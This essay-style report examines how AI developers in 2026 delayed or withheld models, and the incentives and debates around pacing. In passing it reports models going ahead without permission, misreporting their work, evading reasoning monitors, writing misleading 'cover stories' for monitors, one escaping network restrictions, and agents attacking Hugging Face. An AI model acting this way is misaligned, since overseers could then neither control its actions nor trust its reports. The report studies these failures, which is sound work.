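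Cases that became known because they ended badly can't show how common these failures are. Suppose expert testers voice doubts before 40 of 100 releases, and four of those 40 go badly while the other 96 releases go well. Someone who studied only the four failures would find an overruled doubt every time. But a company that held back every release its testers doubted would delay nine harmless releases for each bad one it prevented. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and the value of its testers' doubts in April 2025 depends partly on how often they had similar doubts about the others.

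The known cases also depend on which developers look for them. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched, and a developer that never searched would have none to report. Even Anthropic's thorough search doesn't provide a single failure rate. In its first review, it found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. It later counted seven among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts came from work in which a model had little chance of reaching an outside system.

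## Releases held back and promises to wait

Developers have also held models back before anything went wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done badly on alignment tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had spent a few weeks using Mythos Preview to look for security flaws, and had found thousands that nobody knew about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anyone with the model might have found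 and used such flaws before the software's owners could fix them.

On 7 April, Anthropic therefore gave the model only to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. These organisations were to find and fix flaws while Anthropic developed safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Nine weeks later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

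The decision concerned hacking ability much more than alignment. Anthropic was worried about what people would do with the model, and a model that faithfully followed a criminal's instructions would have been just as dangerous. In the earlier numerical example, a developer waits to find out whether its model is misaligned. Anthropic, by contrast, already knew what Mythos Preview could do. It used the time to make a later release less harmful, since attackers can't exploit flaws in other people's software once somebody has repaired them. Such repairs do little to protect users from a model that misleads them.

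Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), gives more qualified support for restricting access. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

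Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the sales it lost. It promised up to $100 million of free use, which probably cost less than that to supply, and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. The partners included some of the largest potential customers for such a model, and Anthropic planned to charge them once the free use ran out. A limited release like this gives up much less revenue than withholding a model from everyone.

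Officials imposed some of the delays that followed. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Neither delay is evidence of what the companies would have done on their own.

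### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. In tests, the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, but also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

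Anthropic had faced much the same trade-off with Mythos 5, when it chose the version that employees found more usable over one trained to accept failure. OpenAI made the opposite choice. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, it had promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, and this time they did. But it decided this two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing, and it might have decided differently at another time.

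GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. OpenAI had planned a release for October, so customers got their next Astra model 17 to 47 days late, depending on the planned date.

It is less clear what OpenAI fixed in that time. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The replacement was therefore slightly worse at honest reporting than the model already on sale, even though dishonest reporting was one reason OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

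A developer that requires only that each model be about as good as the last will catch a sharp decline but may miss a gradual one. If each release misreported its work 5% more often than the one before, the rate would be 63% higher after ten releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stricter process, in which a model must pass a safety review before each new stage and staff write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

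No one has published a figure for the cost of the delay either. While customers waited, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some programming benchmarks, and Google's cheaper Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on a general capability index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 on that index, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and Fable 5.2 65. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62, which put OpenAI back in second place.

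GPT-6 Astra had been OpenAI's best public model for 75 days by then. A delay of 17 to 47 days is a large part of such a short product life, but OpenAI didn't lose that share of its sales, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer with nothing else to sell would have lost much more. The delay does not seem to have deterred investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

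The competitive harm from a separate pause is harder to isolate. On 20 September, a research model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and resumed after cutting them off from the internet. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

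### A few weeks at a time

OpenAI had also slowed down in August, partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for models the company meant to release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The new monitoring is permanent and uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

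At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

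| What the company held back | Main concern | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking by users | Nine weeks until the public release of a similar model |
| Training of OpenAI models meant for release | Security and monitoring | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment | 17 to 47 days until the next Astra model |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Security and alignment | At least six weeks |

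Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Six weeks is short compared with the year-long pause Gan modelled for a single developer. Under Gan's formula, a six-week pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, but only if all the freed computing power went to safety research.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect a six-week delay to do the company serious damage. The rise doesn't mean that they welcomed the delay, because other news also moves AI companies' shares.

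### What the safety frameworks promise

None of these delays relied on a fixed promise to stop. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in 2023, which committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It dropped that commitment in a February 2026 revision. Under the new policy, it will delay development if it judges both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

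Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This argument is right if one developer's restraint only changes who gets there first, as in Tan's model. It is less convincing if rivals slow down in response, as they do in the main version of Gan's three-developer model.

Asking only the leader to wait makes some sense, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader that slows down removes the danger for a time. But in a close race, every developer could believe that another was ahead, and then the policy would require nobody to wait. Both of Anthropic's conditions also require judgement, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself even though it would lose money by waiting.

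OpenAI took a similar step in April 2025, when it updated its framework to say "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Critics of the change included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025).

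This clause makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to give the same help. But a rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's model better aligned. If that model had a 5% chance of being misaligned before the rival's release, it still has a 5% chance afterward, and the public now faces the risk from two models.

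A developer can also encourage restraint by promising to wait as long as its rivals do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An unconditional promise to wait would give rivals less reason to hold back. But the conditional promise works only if rivals care whether the developer keeps waiting, and a rival that thinks it can win the race may not.

OpenAI has since made firmer statements. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for the company that it will "slow or stop" work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, as its framework requires. But the 2025 clause lets OpenAI change what counts as sufficient. A fixed commitment would give outsiders a clearer standard for judging the company, although a company can easily withdraw one, as Anthropic's revision shows.

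### Trying to wait together

Developers that would lose too much by waiting alone might agree to wait together. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

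On 28 July, employees of several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, after which capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

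thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 1,224 signatures. An early count found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's and DeepMind's. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which thezvi considers a strength because people who disagree about the present danger could still sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, found the wording too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, it would be closed immediately. The mild wording probably won the statement signatures, but it also makes them weaker evidence that the companies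 would accept a costly delay, since asking a government to develop tools requires little of them.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five state lawmakers called on developers to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. They argued that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They published the statement on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

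Later that month, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and cooperation between companies and governments. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Lehane had already written that OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

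The proposals became more specific at the end of November. Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments before developers train or internally use a new leading model, and to require independent tests that could lead officials to block it. He also proposed making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Altman and Brockman proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. They would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

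OpenAI also published its own progress on perplexity. A shared measure could make it easier for rivals to match each other's pace, as Fudenberg and Koh's results on secrecy suggest. But a company can make a model more capable by rewarding it for completing tasks, and perplexity may not capture that progress. Perplexity doesn't measure alignment either. At the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

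President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, and has played down broader concerns about AI, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Yet his administration had delayed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei welcomed the administration's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but said that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Delaying individual models also does not let developers verify that their rivals are waiting.

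### Whether waiting together is legal

Competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

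The earlier example of two developers racing for one market shows why the question is hard. Waiting together for the better test raises their combined profit by 3.5, which a court might find suspicious, but it also reduces the expected damage to everyone by 70. Customers waiting for a product cannot easily tell whether the companies are testing it or just enjoying the lack of competition.

If developers agreed on a test and each could release its model as soon as it passed, they would still compete to pass first. An agreement on release dates or the speed of research would restrict competition much more. A law that set the same standard for every developer would avoid this problem, because they would not need an agreement with one another. Even developers who are sincerely willing to wait therefore have a reason to ask for legislation.

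### Incumbents, China and the companies' own pace

Legislation might also help today's leading AI developers keep their position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that companies with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and then keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never aligning the officials who could block it.

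Lehane answers the first point by limiting the rules to the handful of companies with the most capable systems, which would spare start-ups and most open models. That protects small companies, but a challenger close to the frontier would still have to wait while the leaders went on selling the models they had already released. On the second point, Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed limiting the power to block models to four dangers, including hacking and loss of control, and adding protections against political favouritism. How well such rules worked would depend on who wrote the tests and whether a newcomer could afford to take them. A company's self-interest does not make the rule a bad one, but it is a reason to examine these details.

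The concern about China is strongest for long pauses that only American companies observe. Amodei estimates that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Two successive 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead entirely if they stopped all American progress while Chinese developers kept going. The waits would not stop all progress, though, because researchers could keep working with older models.

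Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with measures to slow China down. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres and crack down on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If Chinese developers learn a lot by distilling American models, slower American releases would slow them too. But the plan depends on export controls working, and it gives China little reason to join an agreement.

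Developers could voluntarily do some of what they ask the law to require. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new leading model in research on future models, with an exception for safety work, while Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days. A company that waits alone bears all of the delay but receives only part of the benefit, so it can consistently accept a longer wait as a common rule than it would adopt alone. This explains why the voluntary wait is shorter, but not why two weeks would be enough to study a new model.

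Companies also change their minds about how much caution they need. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within about a month, Anthropic had found a fourth case of Claude breaking into a real system and concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned.

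Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei replies that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since it could let authoritarian states build such AI first and would delay the benefits. He also says he believes AI can be built safely.

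The leading companies have kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the research.

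## Surveys and accounts from inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, company leaders called for a slower pace while their companies kept releasing models. Some leaders may have been insincere, but an organisation can also move faster than most of its members would like. A release depends on engineers, product managers, safety researchers and executives, whose work and pay give them different reasons to hurry or wait.

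### What companies measure and reward

A company can easily see the sales it loses by delaying a launch, but it has no such record of the disasters a delay prevents. Suppose more careful testing cuts the share of releases that go seriously wrong from 10% to 5%. The company would need about 435 releases before the change and 435 after it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At 20 releases a year, that would take more than 40 years.

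The Vanguard USA summarizes an account by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI. He described building Codex, the company's coding agent, as a "mad-dash sprint" that took a small team seven weeks. OpenAI had tripled its workforce to over 3,000 in a year, and he wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly". He also said that many staff worked on safety and that most of their work went unpublished. They dealt with threats such as hate speech, biological weapons and self-harm, so his account contains little about how OpenAI checked alignment. It is good evidence that the company worked in haste, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a test.

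Product and safety teams also have different goals. A product team gets credit for launches and users, while a safety team gets credit for finding faults. If a safety team is blamed for every fault it misses but loses nothing when a launch is delayed, it may ask for more testing than is worthwhile. Executives have to weigh both teams' arguments, and the product team usually has better data. For example, when OpenAI launched its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it had favorable ratings from users and unfavorable impressions from a few testers.

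Many employees own shares in their company, which can give them a reason to be careful, since a scandal would lower the share price. Suppose a delay would cut the company's value by 1% but prevent a failure that has a 5% chance of happening and would cut the value by 40%. Releasing now has an expected cost of 2%, so an employee who must keep the shares for years should prefer the delay. But if the employee can sell soon, and only a quarter of such failures would come to light before then, the expected cost falls to 0.5%, which is less than the 1% lost by delaying, so the employee does better if the company releases now.

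A stock-market listing makes shares easier to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that within the same two weeks in June, both companies also warned that AI was advancing too fast and released their most powerful models yet. The timing looks bad, but it could reflect sincere worry under competitive pressure just as easily as marketing.

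Investors' interests don't always favour speed. A listed company has to disclose material risks, and its shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a six-week delay in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in early September that it would at first limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, while Anthropic updated its models in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Both companies were preparing to list, so that alone can't explain why OpenAI stressed caution and Anthropic focused on customers.

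A company can become more confident without anyone changing their mind if its more worried researchers are more likely to leave. Suppose half of its researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and half at 20%, and that each year 10% of the first group and 30% of the second leave. After three years, the average estimate among those who remain would fall from 11% to about 8%.

This doesn't describe Anthropic very well, because some people join it out of worry about AI. Selection there may favour people who think the danger is real but would rather their own company built advanced AI first. In Tan's model, that preference is an extra reason to hurry.

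### Normalisation of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes another way a careful organisation can become less careful. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

Engineers had first found damage to such a seal in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design didn't allow for any damage. They studied it and concluded that a margin of safety remained, and the flights continued. Each safe return made some damage seem more normal, so when worse damage appeared, it was only slightly beyond what they had already accepted. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged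 the advice, and the engineers' own managers then reversed it.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which small departures from a standard gradually become the new standard. She found that the managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the risk was acceptable. Budget and schedule pressure had affected what seemed reasonable to them, without anyone having to decide to trade safety for speed.

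A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance that the first 24 all returned safely.

Developers may also be getting used to evaluation awareness, which is a model's knowledge that it is being tested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that this had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Developers know that it weakens their tests, but they still rely partly on those tests when deciding to release models.

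The warnings that OpenAI staff passed over before the Hugging Face attack also partly fit the pattern. But staff saw the agents' message board only twice in about a month, a much shorter history than NASA's, and those on call in June may not have known about the first sighting. Better evidence would be a series of written decisions in which a company accepted more and more of the same fault.

When a company changes a rule openly, outsiders can object. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The new version could be stricter or looser.

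### Staff who spoke out

Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on 8 September, in posts that reached more than 100 million people. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

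He also compared his two employers in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the risks to civilisation. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand the risks well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, and so feel they must build the technology themselves.

In his interview with Mills, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He added that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. His testimony is therefore much better evidence of why the company races than of whether it has tested too little. He worked on pretraining and may have seen few release decisions.

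Coxon had little to gain financially. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and he still owns OpenAI shares, which a slowdown might make less valuable. Some supporters of faster development see his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. In *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile carried by Hindustan Times, he said he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and they quickly spread his posts. Their sharing explains some of the attention but doesn't affect whether he was right. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets.

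Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The probability is a personal estimate. His statement about the plan is stronger evidence, because he is in a position to know and it doesn't make his employer look good. However, people who work on alignment also benefit when others take the problem seriously.

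MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stated policy is to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so Huang has an interest too.

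Coxon's view was common at least among those of his colleagues who talk to reporters. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) draws on accounts from a dozen employees of several companies, six of whom said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, but that some rivals might not agree, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

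Some of the pressure to hurry comes from executives, but researchers who love the work and want to beat the other team also hurry without being told. *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a September Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes OpenAI researchers calling each other excitedly after the company's latest model solved a famous mathematical problem. They had tried the problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it.

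The same report quotes Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, who wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but he gave up nothing by saying so, whereas Coxon gave up shares. The report also describes the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic and OpenAI had financial reasons to postpone their listings and that talk of safety was convenient. Anthropic listed within about two months, which counts against that suspicion in Anthropic's case.

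Employees who left earlier had raised similar concerns. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on the risks of very powerful AI until he left in 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024) also quotes William Saunders, a research engineer, who objected to the attitude of releasing things and fixing them afterwards. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he didn't say which actions, so nobody can check the claim against a release.

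### Models too dangerous to sell

The most direct testimony about release decisions comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026), which draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

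OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to delays it had already made in pretraining.

Two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the thousands who work at these companies, and employees who are satisfied with the safety work have less reason to call a reporter. All of the critics were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many work on safety or have seen the test results. But when so many people tell a reporter the same thing, there is probably a real debate, even if its size is unknown.

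Documents support some of what these people told Mills. For example, they said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them, and OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra had already produced evidence of this. The fear about profits is a prediction, so no document can confirm it yet. The same executives had recently accepted several delays, all short.

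Part of the debate was whether to keep the best models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some misuse, but as Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Withholding a model from customers can also be profitable. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about whether companies would release AI that could significantly speed up AI research. In 12 interviews, researchers said a release might help competitors, and in 10 they said that serving customers takes computing power away from the company's own research. In only six did they mention wanting to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Researchers who expected a public release cited competition and the need for funds, as well as responsible decision-making. A company that withholds a model may therefore be doing so out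 of caution, or because it benefits more from using the model itself.

### Surveys and signatories' comments

Surveys could reach employees whom reporters miss, but the published ones contain little about release decisions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals. Safety researchers mostly wanted artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon", while 36% of industry respondents preferred rapid development. The published percentages suggest that 86 people gave their occupation and 14 of them worked in industry, so the 36% would be five people, far too few to show what company staff think.

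*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority, up from 68% a year earlier. The paper takes this as a sign of systemic underinvestment. It may be, but researchers often want more research, and someone can favour a bigger safety budget without wanting to delay a model's release.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views. One participant predicted that competition will push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". This is the claim at issue, but it is one person's forecast about firms in general.

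None of these studies asked a representative sample of developers' staff how long they would wait for a better test. A survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, comes closer. It is open to staff at six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and asks how their employers evaluate concerns and what stops people from raising them. Participation is voluntary and respondents need not name their employer, which protects them but will make it hard to calculate a response rate or compare companies.

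*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces all 70 comments on the July pacing statement that were public on 28 July, when the statement had 1,134 signatories. About a quarter of the comments mention a race or competitive pressure. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic had seen how the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", though he didn't think it was dangerous yet. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that competition forced all the companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" every few months to prevent new risks.

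Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on alignment at Google, wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

Even people who signed disagreed about slowing down. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI didn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors advanced. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, signed despite firmly opposing regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

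None of the 70 comments describes the writer's own company shortening a test or releasing a model against advice. Such cases may be rare, or employees may be unwilling to describe them under their own names. Anonymous signatories made up 24% of the total but wrote only five of the comments. A comment detailed enough to be useful might also have identified its author.

The signatories chose to sign, so the comments can't show how common their views are. The large majority of employees didn't sign. Some of them disagreed, some feared the consequences and some never got round to it.

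### Boards, committees and the right to speak

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public-benefit corporations, a legal structure meant to make profit less dominant. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This protects directors who choose caution from the charge that they have neglected profits, but it does little to force them to be cautious, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance.

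Anthropic also created a trust, whose members own no shares, and gave it the power to choose a majority of the company's directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the company, and a safety committee of the board can delay a release. The people in these bodies would lose less from a delay than shareholders and managers would. But they depend on staff for information, and an outside director who sees only a summary may never hear about a tester's doubts.

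OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Most of the employees threatened to leave, he returned within days, and the company replaced most of the directors. Although the dispute wasn't about a particular model's release, it suggests that a board can struggle to overrule a chief executive whom staff and investors support, whatever its formal powers.

At least one written rule has changed a release. Axios reports that OpenAI's slowdown in August came partly from the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI later said that Astra had reached that threshold for hacking, and released it with limits on its hacking abilities. The rule affected both the timing and the product, but it concerned what users could do with the model, not whether the model was aligned. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment, the company's head of safety systems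 explained the decision. It is unclear whether the board's safety committee played any part.

If boards and committees fail, employees can warn the public, but their shares may give them a reason to keep quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested shares. The company dropped this policy after it became public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

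*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* found that five of six leading developers hadn't published theirs. Even a good policy may not help an employee in court, because American employment contracts usually let the company dismiss staff at will. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported a problem internally. That doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, since most people probably report internally first.

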